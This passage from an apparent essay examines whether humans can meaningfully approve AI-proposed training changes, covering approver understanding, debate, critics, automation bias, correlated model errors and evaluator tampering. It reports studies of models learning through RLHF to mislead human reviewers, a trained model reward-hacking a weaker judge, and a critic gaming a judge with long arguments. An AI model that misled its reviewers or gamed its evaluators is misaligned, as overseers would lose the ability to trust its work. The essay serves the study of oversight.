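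An approver of the labelling proposal would need to spot that a higher final score does not show when a model catches its mistakes, explain without help how a label on one step ends up changing the weights, and recognise that trials on small models cannot settle whether the flagship is safe. Lin and colleagues require only the understanding that oversight depends on, so the approver would not need to know how to write the training code.

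Lin and colleagues insist on testing people without AI assistance. A clear explanation can convince readers that they understand something they could not reconstruct themselves, and *Understanding-First AI Engineering* cites a similar warning by Messeri and Crockett about illusions of understanding in science that uses AI. The suggested tests for software engineers include diagnosing a planted bug. The planted proposals that a developer might use to estimate an approver's catch rate could also test understanding if the approver had to explain each flaw's consequences.

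The most distinctive claim is that oversight collapses suddenly. While the AI system works well, it makes up for what people have forgotten, so nobody notices the loss. When something unusual happens, people need to work out which assumption failed, and can't. Willison quotes software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey's account of a student team with a similar problem. By the seventh or eighth week, the students could not make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but the deeper problem was that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions.

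One team's trouble does not establish a general threshold. Lin and colleagues offer an argument but no data of their own, and they do not say how to locate the threshold for a particular role. Understanding could equally decline gradually, with each loss slightly raising the chance of a bad approval. Regular unaided tests would be useful in either case. If a role makes the necessary understanding impossible, Lin and colleagues would change the workflow, narrow the role or move responsibility to someone who can exercise it. They would not keep holding a person accountable for decisions that the person cannot assess.

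### A trial of learning with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people who use AI learn less about the work they are doing. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

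The group with the assistant scored on average 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin report this as 17 per cent, although 4.15 is closer to 15 per cent of 27. The group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill that an overseer of AI-written code most needs. A likely reason is that people without the assistant made more mistakes and had to fix them. They typically ran into three errors, compared with one for people who had the assistant.

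Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use from screen recordings. Participants who had the assistant write all the code, relied on it increasingly, or repeatedly asked it to fix or check their work had average scores between 24 and 39 per cent. Those who asked only about concepts, requested explanations along with the code, or generated code first and then asked questions about it had average scores between 65 and 86 per cent. Each pattern included only two to seven people. Participants also chose how to work, so the more curious or able ones may have scored higher anyway.

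The trial measured what people learned about a new tool in about an hour, not whether experienced researchers lose skills over several years, which would matter more for approvers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) warns against reading such studies as proof that AI is eroding learning on a large scale, and suggests that the effect depends on how people and AI divide the thinking. The trial is still a reason for an approver to predict a result before seeing the system's answer, and to work through part of the analysis by hand. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a similar point about AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that a human in the loop helps only if that person "can independently see into the loop".

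### Trusting a more capable successor

Training and unaided tests can help approvers who could understand a proposal given enough time, but they help less if the system that wrote the proposal, or the successor it would create, is far more capable than any person.

In 2015, long before AI systems could do research, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied a version of this problem by considering how an AI system could trust a smarter version of itself. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), an agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent must therefore reason about its successor more abstractly, which Fallenstein and Soares call Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Similarly, a weak chess player can be confident that a grandmaster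 will beat them without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why it is hard to justify trusting a successor that will act by itself. The approver needs confidence in every judgment the successor might make, whereas approving a single action requires only a judgment about that action.

Suppose that system A acts only after proving an action safe, and wants to hand over to system B, which follows the same rule. A has to prove that whenever B proves an action safe, the action really is safe. If B uses the same rules of proof as A, then A is in effect trying to prove that its own proofs can always be trusted. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, shows that it cannot. If □*P* stands for "*P* is provable", the theorem states that a system can prove

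□*P* → *P*

only if it can already prove *P*. A system that could prove this for every *P* could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. In the simplest version of the problem, A can fully trust only a successor with weaker rules of proof than its own, which is an awkward limit on a system that is supposed to improve.

Researchers have since looked for ways around this obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), for example, presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that proofs would not provide certainty anyway, because a proof about the real world depends on assumptions about how likely various observations are and whether the agent's memory is reliable. Fallenstein and Soares themselves thought real systems were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, and used proofs as the best available model of abstract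 reasoning.

A human approver does not reason by formal proof, so Löb's theorem does not directly limit what they can reasonably believe, but approving a successor still differs from approving an action. Someone who permits a flagship model to help design the next one accepts in advance many decisions they will never see. Their confidence has to rest on general facts about the model, such as what it aims at and how it responds to correction. Human approvers also cannot write out precisely what they want. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that an agent with this limitation will struggle to guarantee its successor's help, even if it is free to design the successor exactly as it likes.

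### Cognitive comparability and alien science

People often trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks how far such trust could extend to a superintelligent AI with political authority. Rost argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern.

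One theory Rost examines is the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On this view, people need not understand the authority's reasoning as long as they can judge its track record independently. A legislature can leave interest rates to a central bank partly because anyone can see whether prices are rising. If the only evidence of good performance came from the bank, its record would be no reason to trust it.

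An AI system that proposes training changes could earn trust through its record if people could check how its earlier changes turned out. They can check the effects on speed and, with more effort, on benchmark scores, but they cannot yet check whether the resulting models have hidden aims. A long series of models with no visible problems might be aligned, or might have problems nobody has found.

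Rost also warns that safeguards that normally work independently may fail together when the difference in ability is very large, because they all depend on people's capacity to oversee the system. If an approver cannot follow a proposal, an auditor, a review board and a regulator may fail for the same reason. Adding more people would then provide much less protection than it appears to.

Rost's case is more extreme than the approval of a training change, since approvers keep the formal power to refuse and current systems are not superintelligent. Yet Anthropic raises a similar concern about its own automated researchers. It reports that people can still interpret what the agents in its weak supervision project did and why, but warns that future systems might produce an "alien science", with ideas that are much harder for people to verify or that contain corruptions that are hard to catch.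 It therefore calls for evaluations that the agents cannot tamper with, and for people to inspect the agents' methods as well as their results.

### Understanding the test instead of the change

One reply is that an approver who cannot understand a change can still understand how it was tested. A person who has no idea why a chess program chose a move can still count its wins. Likewise, an approver could know little about the new training method but know exactly how the fresh test questions were built, who held them and how many attempts the system made. This would fit Fallenstein and Soares's principle, because it requires predicting results rather than each decision.

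The reply works well when the test measures what the approver cares about under the conditions of actual use. A game of chess meets this standard because winning is the whole aim. Faster training code that must give identical output comes close. In both cases, requiring the approver to understand the change would add delay but little safety.

Testing fails when a harmful property lies outside what the test measures, as the contaminant in heparin did. The people who ran the purity tests could have explained them in detail and would still have passed the contaminated batches. Knowledge of the supply chain gave separate protection, and the equivalent for AI is a record of where the training data came from and what the proposing system tried. An approver who relies on a test of a method they do not understand therefore needs to know more about how the change came about.

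If the model can recognise the test, even an approver who knows everything about the questions and the scoring must also know something about the model itself to interpret its score.

For the labelling proposal, a good test could replace an explanation of why the step labels raise the mathematics score. If an approver has no comparable test of safety for the flagship, they could still let it do work whose results people can check without trusting it, such as speeding up code, but refuse to let it help design its successor.

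## How AI assistance changes the accuracy of review

An approver who relies on tests will usually need AI help with them, because the logs and experiments behind one proposal can take weeks to check by hand. The help is worthwhile if the person and the AI together catch more bad proposals than the person would alone. Keeping the person in the review is justified only if the two together also catch more than the AI would alone. Researchers have made both comparisons, mostly on tasks that are much easier to score than a training change.

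### What the person still sees

AI can take several roles in a review, and each gives the approver a different view of the proposal. The table shows what each role would mean for the labelling proposal.

| AI's role | What the AI does | What the approver still sees |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Reads the code and logs and lists suspected faults | The whole proposal, plus places to look |
| Running tests | Trains the comparison models and measures their scores | The scores, and the test design on request |
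| Grading | Marks each written solution as sound or unsound | Totals and averages, but few of the solutions |
| Summarising | Condenses weeks of logs into two pages | Only what the summary includes |
| Arguing both sides | One copy defends the step labels and another attacks them | Two opposing cases, plus the proposal if there is time to read it |

A list of suspected faults gives the approver something to read alongside the proposal, whereas grades and summaries tend to replace the proposal. If the AI misses a fault, an approver who has the whole proposal might still find it, but one who has only a summary almost certainly won't.

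### Critics that find real faults

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed code change before it can be merged. The company later found that this tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the figure measures what the AI adds to human review. If a person misses 40 per cent of flaws and an AI catches a third of those, the two together miss about 27 per cent.

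That is a useful improvement, but it may not carry over to training changes. A bug that breaks a website is much easier to recognise as a fault than a reward that teaches a model to be persuasive. The figure also leaves out false alarms, which take up reviewers' time and can lead them to ignore real warnings.

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that criticisms written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

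In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained AI critics to find bugs in AI-written code. The critics found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones. In that experiment, people mainly contributed by rejecting false alarms. An approver who did the same would keep good proposals from being wrongly refused, but would not stop more bad ones than the critic would alone.

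### Debate

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, either a person or a weaker model. They hoped each side would expose the other's errors, including errors the judge could not have found.

Early results on debate were mixed. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. When everyone had the same information, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no consistent advantage over a judge who answered the question without a debate. Some of the benefit in the first experiment probably came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. An approver has access to the logs, like the judge in the second experiment, but an approver who has no time to read them is closer to the judge in the first.

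Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge. A strong model solved programming problems or abstract puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI judge decided whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution. In the other two it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

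Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and none of the judges was human. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. If this also holds for people, stopping after one critique would save an approver time.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 participants. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the share who chose the correct statement from a pair from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI advocate argued for one of the statements, which might be the false one, accuracy did not improve (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after).

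A proposal's written justification is much like the single advocate's argument, so an approver has good reason to ask for an opposing case. But after a debate, participants were still wrong in more than two fifths of cases, when guessing would have been wrong in half. A weighted vote among several people did better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

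### Automation bias

AI help can also make people worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied it in radiologists, who rated how suspicious each breast scan looked on a standard scale. According to Physician's Weekly (2023), 27 radiologists read 50 scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten scans, but some were wrong for the other 40.

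The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating almost 80 per cent of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and less than 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Inside Precision Medicine reports that accuracy fell from 82 to 45.5 per cent among radiologists who averaged more than 15 years of experience. These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they don't show that radiologists would do better without advice. A system that is nearly always right could still improve their overall accuracy. An approver has more reason to worry about the system's rare errors, because a single dangerous proposal that the AI wrongly clears could outweigh many correct verdicts.

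A newer study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the approver's work. Its tasks included spotting deceptive answers and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The study collected 35,613 judgments from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions. Groups of three raters working without help were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 65.3 per cent. They often made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right 78.0 per cent of the time.

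Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of assistance. In one, Claude Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7 and 64.5 per cent, but raters corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. Their accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent on questions that Sonnet got wrong, and from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent on those that Gemini got wrong.

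The effect also appeared in a task much like refusing a bad proposal. Raters recognised 89.7 per cent of the unsafe plans in one set without help, but 81.2 or 84.9 per cent with it, depending on the method. The comparison was not a randomised trial, and the raters were not AI researchers, so the size of the effect could be quite different for expert approvers. But a developer that measured only overall accuracy would not have noticed this drop.

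In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system check whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of human raters was right 80.6 per cent of the time. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, however, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Using the human answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

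Accuracy rose further, to 91.3 per cent, when the people judging those sentences could see the evidence the AI had found but not its verdict. Showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. This is the clearest example of people and AI together outperforming either alone, but it depended on the AI having low confidence where it was likely to be wrong, because a person would never have seen a confident mistake. When Shi and colleagues tried 260 ways of choosing automatically between human and AI answers, the results were on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two throughout.

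The benefit also faded in Jain and colleagues' experiments. As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of assistance that pushed them towards an answer became harmful. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi expect long use of AI agents to weaken oversight in other ways. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they describe "approval fatigue", where people stop paying attention because an agent asks for permission so often. They also cite developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. If developers then train agents on these careless approvals, the next agents may learn to depend on the carelessness. Their argument is based on other people's research rather than a new experiment, but both studies of raters fit its main concern.

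For the labelling proposal, the approver could ask the assistant to find the runs and log entries relevant to a particular doubt, without giving its own conclusions. The approver would then write down a provisional decision before reading any AI verdict. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this kind of sequence. It would also let the developer count how often people change a correct decision after seeing bad advice.

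### Models trained on human approval

Assistance becomes less trustworthy when the system giving it has learned what people find convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reinforcement learning to train two small language models, of about seven billion weights each, with rewards that imitated human approval. For programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because human reviewers had tended to write only a few simple tests.

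People then judged the models' work, with three minutes for an answer about a long text and ten minutes for a program. After the models' training, people approved their programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were barely more correct. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. In one version of the text task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent.

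The text model learned to select or invent evidence for its answers, and the programming model learned to write code that was harder to read and that passed the reviewers' tests despite being wrong. Nobody had told either model to mislead anyone. A detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance here.

Reviewers with more time would presumably catch more, and larger models might behave differently. The experiment still makes it more plausible that a proposing system rewarded for approvals would learn to exploit its reviewers. The same applies to a critic or summariser trained on approvers' helpfulness ratings, since approvers cannot lower a rating for a flaw that they missed and the assistant did not point out.

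### Flaws that both miss

Suppose the approver misses 40 per cent of flaws, the AI misses 10 per cent, and the developer refuses a proposal if either finds a flaw. If their errors are independent, both miss only 4 per cent (0.4 × 0.1). If the approver also misses every flaw that the AI misses, both miss 10 per cent, and the approver adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If *h* and *a* are the shares that the human and the AI miss, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is

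*ha* + *ρ*√[*h*(1 − *h*)*a*(1 − *a*)].

With these numbers, it equals 4 per cent plus 14.7 per cent times *ρ*, so a modest correlation of 0.2 raises it from 4 per cent to about 7 per cent.

An equivalent but more practical calculation uses the share of the AI's misses that the approver catches. The table applies it to 50 bad proposals, the number in the earlier invented example. The two middle rows use rates that Shi and colleagues measured with Claude Sonnet on other tasks, so those rates are only illustrative.

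| Share of the AI's misses that the approver catches | Flaws that both miss | Bad proposals approved out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (independent errors) | 4.0% | 2.0 |
| 36.7% (raters without AI help) | 6.3% | 3.2 |
| 20.6% (raters with AI help) | 7.9% | 4.0 |
| None (complete overlap) | 10.0% | 5.0 |

The approver alone would let 20 bad proposals through, so every row is a large improvement on that. The AI alone would let five through. An approver who worked separately from the AI would stop about two of those five, while an approver who saw the AI's answers first would stop only one.

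Refusing whenever either the approver or the AI objects also means rejecting more good proposals. If each wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good proposals, independently of the other, together they will reject 19 per cent. The approver could reject fewer good proposals by overruling AI objections that seem mistaken, but would then approve some of the bad proposals that the AI had caught. If the proposing system learns from refusals, the AI's miss rate will probably rise over time, as a human reviewer's would.

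### How similar different models' errors are

Two AI reviewers' errors are usually correlated, so adding a second reviewer helps much less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

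An AI judge is too generous to models that make errors similar to its own. In Kim and colleagues' tests, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model graded a small Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a more capable Llama model as 67 per cent correct. All nine judges in their study favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. This is a reason for caution about alignment audits that use a company's models to examine a closely related one, as when Claude models served as auditor and judge in Petri.

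Larger panels help less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges have an average correlation *φ* between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*].

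On the main set of 1,000 questions, the correlation *φ* was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. People also disagreed on some of these questions, so a few of the errors may be differences of opinion. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5, although at least one model had the right answer 98.4 per cent of the time.

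Choosing models from different families does not stop them from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of open models by reading their judgments from their internal activity. With one method, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36), but the mixed pairs still jointly accepted 8.9 per cent of false claims, compared with 9.8 per cent for same-family pairs. With another method, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as its family.

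People seem to give more independent opinions than a second model does. In Shi and colleagues' study, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors. So a person who is no more accurate than a second model may still be a more useful reviewer, provided they judge the proposal before seeing the first model's conclusion.

### Who checks the evaluator

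If an AI system evaluates a proposal, the approver needs to know how reliable the evaluator is. A second AI system could assess the evaluator, but then the approver would need to know how reliable the second system is, and so on without end.

Overall accuracy is not enough to judge an AI evaluator. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated reviewer for machine-learning papers that was about as accurate as human reviewers when each kind of decision counted equally. But it accepted 52 per cent of the 2025 papers that a leading conference had rejected, while the equivalent figure for people in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment was 17 per cent. Its overall accuracy was still similar because it rejected fewer of the papers that the conference had accepted. These acceptances are not all serious mistakes, since a conference can reject a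 paper that is sound but dull, but an approver would still want to know how often the evaluator misses bad proposals.

Staff can plant flaws in proposals to test whether an approver catches what an AI evaluator misses, just as they can with a human evaluator. Suppose they hide 200 flaws in otherwise good proposals, the AI evaluator misses 20, and the approver, working separately, catches 12 of those 20. That is what independent errors would produce if the approver misses 40 per cent of flaws overall. If the approver caught none of the 20, the human review would add no protection against flaws of these kinds. The two reviewers' overall catch rates would not distinguish these cases. The test is limited because people can plant only flaws they can think of, and an evaluator might recognise the planted ones as a test.

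Gorbett and colleagues offer a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The developer separately gives an evaluator a claim and its opposite, such as "the gain disappears when the labels are shuffled" and "the gain remains when the labels are shuffled". An evaluator that accepts both must be wrong about one, and two evaluators that each accept both must share an error. In tests on models' written answers, the check exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of shared errors, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes. It cannot detect the rest, in which both evaluators consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

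Using another developer's model as the evaluator would reduce the risk of it favouring models related to it. However, models from different companies make many of the same errors, so its approval should count for far less than a second independent opinion. The developer seeking the review would also have to share unreleased research with a competitor's system, or run an open model that may be less capable.

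An older model is another candidate. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The main aim is to slow progress, but the lag would also delay the point at which the models doing research are capable enough to sabotage it or align the next model to themselves. AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, so the newest model might still act as evaluator.

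A developer could apply the same nine-month lag to evaluators instead. If the proposing system was newer than the evaluator, it could not have influenced the evaluator's training, and staff would have had nine months to learn the evaluator's weaknesses. However, the evaluator would be less capable. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a nine-month lag means an almost fivefold difference in task length.

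Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* how a stronger model can exploit a weaker judge. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a smaller Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. The trained model soon learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer. The trained model's peak accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent when it was trained on the correct answers.

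The critic could exploit the judge as well. Without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also restricted how much a critic could explain. An older evaluator is therefore reasonable for a final check if the proposing system never receives the verdict, but risky if that system trains on its verdicts.

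People can also spot-check an AI system's work. For the labelling proposal, a mathematician could label 60 randomly chosen steps before seeing the AI's labels. If 5 per cent of the AI's labels were wrong, the sample would have a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one error. If only 0.5 per cent were wrong, the chance would be 26 per cent, so the mathematician should also examine steps that an AI critic considers suspicious. Those steps would have to be kept separate from the random sample, because only the random sample can be used to estimate the overall error rate.

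## Whether sign-off based on AI evaluation is human judgment

Spot checks and planted flaws can show an approver how often an AI evaluator is right, but they do not establish who is deciding when the approver signs whatever the evaluator recommends. The Beijing statement requires human approval, but a developer could comply with its wording while one AI system proposed all the changes and another, in practice, accepted them.

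### Reliable decisions and a person's own decisions

Whether an approver has exercised judgment is a separate question from whether the decision is right. Suppose an AI evaluator catches 90 per cent of bad proposals, and an approver signs whatever it clears. These sign-offs are fairly reliable, but the approver has judged nothing. Another approver who spends a week on the labelling proposal and weighs the trial results has exercised judgment, even if they wrongly conclude that the flagship model will be safe.

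Removing an approver who only signs would not make the developer's decisions less accurate. A person's own judgment is worth having mainly because it might still work when the evaluator fails. The evaluator's 90 per cent figure was measured on past or planted flaws, and a new proposing system may produce flaws of a different kind.

### The argument that the AI decides

The sceptical argument assumes that the AI's output determines the verdict, that the person adds nothing to it, and that whatever determines a verdict in this way makes the decision. If all three assumptions are true, the AI makes the decision and the person's signature only records it.

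A record of agreement cannot show whether the AI's output determines the approver's verdict. An approver who agrees with the AI on 100 proposals out of 100 may have copied its answers, or may have studied the same evidence and reached the same conclusions. The answer depends on what the approver would have done if the AI had recommended the opposite on the same evidence. In the study by Shi and colleagues, raters who had seen Claude Sonnet's suggestions were still right on about a fifth of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, so its output influenced their answers but did not determine all of them.

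A person who signs off on an AI evaluation often adds something, but it may not be judgment. In the United Kingdom, a bill cannot become law without the monarch's assent, which no monarch has refused since 1708. The assent adds legal authority, but nobody supposes that the King has weighed the merits of each bill. An approver's signature could likewise be required without adding judgment. To add judgment, the approver has to contribute something that bears on whether the proposal is good enough, such as a decision about which harms to test for or how much risk is acceptable.

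The sceptical argument's remaining premise is its weakest. A nurse might follow a rule to give a patient medicine whenever their temperature passes 38.5 degrees. The reading determines what the nurse does, but doctors made the decision when they settled which temperature matters and why. A recommendation to approve a training change differs from a temperature reading because someone, or something, has already weighed the evidence to produce it. The argument therefore fails when the AI supplies only measurements, but is much stronger when it supplies conclusions.

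### Ordinary dependence on experts

A defender of AI-based sign-off can reply that people rely on others for most of what they know. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) says he believes that smoking causes lung cancer but has no evidence of his own. An expert who has done the research has good reasons for a belief. A layperson who has not done the research, and might not even understand those reasons, can still have good reasons to think that the expert has them. Hardwig concludes that the layperson's belief is then rational too. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

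Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups in different regions then analysed more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how the team had arrived at a particular number in the paper. In Hardwig's view, either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the group knows it.

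Scientists exercise judgment even though nearly all of them depend on the work of others. An approver who accepts an AI's measurement of the mathematics score is much like a physicist who accepts a number from another group.

However, Hardwig defends the layperson's belief as rational, not as the layperson's own judgment. He argues that on questions for experts, a rational layperson usually "ought (methodologically) not to make up his own mind". A layperson may raise objections but has to let the expert decide whether they are any good. His argument supports trusting a good evaluator, but it also implies the sceptic's main point, that the evaluator does the judging and the layperson judges only whether the evaluator deserves trust.

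An approver has to decide what to do as well as what to believe. A patient can accept a surgeon's estimate that an operation has a 5 per cent chance of causing paralysis and still decide whether that chance is too high. An approver could likewise accept an AI's estimate of a risk and decide whether to take the risk, but only if the AI reports the estimate. If the AI reports only that the risk is acceptable, it has made that decision too.

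### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a similar dispute over a proof that relied on a computer. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. To prove it, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken compiled a long list of local arrangements of countries and argued by hand that any counterexample would have to contain one of them. In 1976 they completed the proof with a computer, which ran for more than a thousand hours to show that none of these arrangements could appear in a smallest counterexample. This ruled out all counterexamples, because if any existed, there would be a smallest one.

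In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting this result meant changing the idea of proof. Until then, he wrote, mathematicians could survey a proof, meaning read and check it from start to finish. Nobody could do that with the computer's calculations, so belief in the theorem rested partly on something like an experiment. He imagined a community whose mathematicians admire a genius named Simon so much that they come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer had the same form, although there was much better evidence that computers were reliable.

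Other philosophers replied within a year. Paul Teller argued that surveying is how people check that they have a proof, and is not part of what makes it one, so the computer had changed only the method of checking. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that long calculations by hand also depend on the empirical belief that the person made no slips.

The history of the proof supports these replies. Appel and Haken's argument by hand used 487 rules, and according to *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009), apparently "no full independent check has ever been made" of it. So the part done by hand was also poorly checked. Even specialists took the proof partly on trust. In *The Four Color Theorem* (2009), a post on a blog about computing theory, the writer tends to believe the original proof, but not from first-hand knowledge. He knows Appel's son, who had described helping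 with the programming.

The proof also shows how people can rely on a machine and still do the judging. Appel and Haken chose the question and worked out why certain calculations would settle it. They could explain what the computer had to establish, though they could not repeat its work by hand. Mathematicians later reduced how much they had to take on trust. Four of them published a simpler proof in 1997, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a general-purpose proof checker verified, including the part that people had argued by hand. Mathematicians have been slower to understand the theorem. Thomas, one of the four who published the simpler proof, described the theorem as "not yet fully understood" in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*.

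An approver who asks an AI to train two models and compare their scores on 500 fresh questions relies on it much as Appel and Haken relied on their computer to check cases in their proof of the four-color theorem. An approver who asks an AI whether the new model is safe has not specified what would settle the question, so relying on the answer is closer to accepting a claim because "Simon says" it is true.

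### Evaluators that are not neutral

Hardwig says a layperson may reject an expert's view if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He adds that bias matters less between experts, because they can test each other's arguments and will discover the bias. So the less an approver can check an AI evaluator's reasoning, the more they need to know about how the developer trained the evaluator and what that training rewarded.

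Appel and Haken's computer had no stake in the four-color theorem, and anyone who doubted the result could write a new program and run it on a different machine. An AI evaluator may be less neutral. It may be a copy of the system that proposed the change, or it may have learned from ratings that rewarded it for approving proposals. It could also have its own aims that a particular successor model would serve, but the first two possibilities are reasons for concern even if it doesn't.

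The proposing system may even have built the evaluator. In a 1984 lecture, computer scientist Ken Thompson explained why inspecting such a tool may not be enough. He described a compiler, a program that turns the code people write into a form computers can run, that adds a secret password whenever it compiles the program that controls logins. When it compiles its own source code, it adds both tricks to the new version of itself. The programmer can then delete the tricks from the source code. Anyone who reads that code will find nothing wrong, but every later version of the compiler will still contain them.

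David Wheeler later developed a way to detect such tampering. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and checks that the output is identical to the suspect compiler. This works because compiling can be made exactly repeatable. But two evaluators trained from the same instructions will usually have different weights, so a mismatch between them would be little evidence of tampering. For the labelling proposal, the simplest precaution is to keep the proposing system away from the evaluator's training, the grading code and the test questions.

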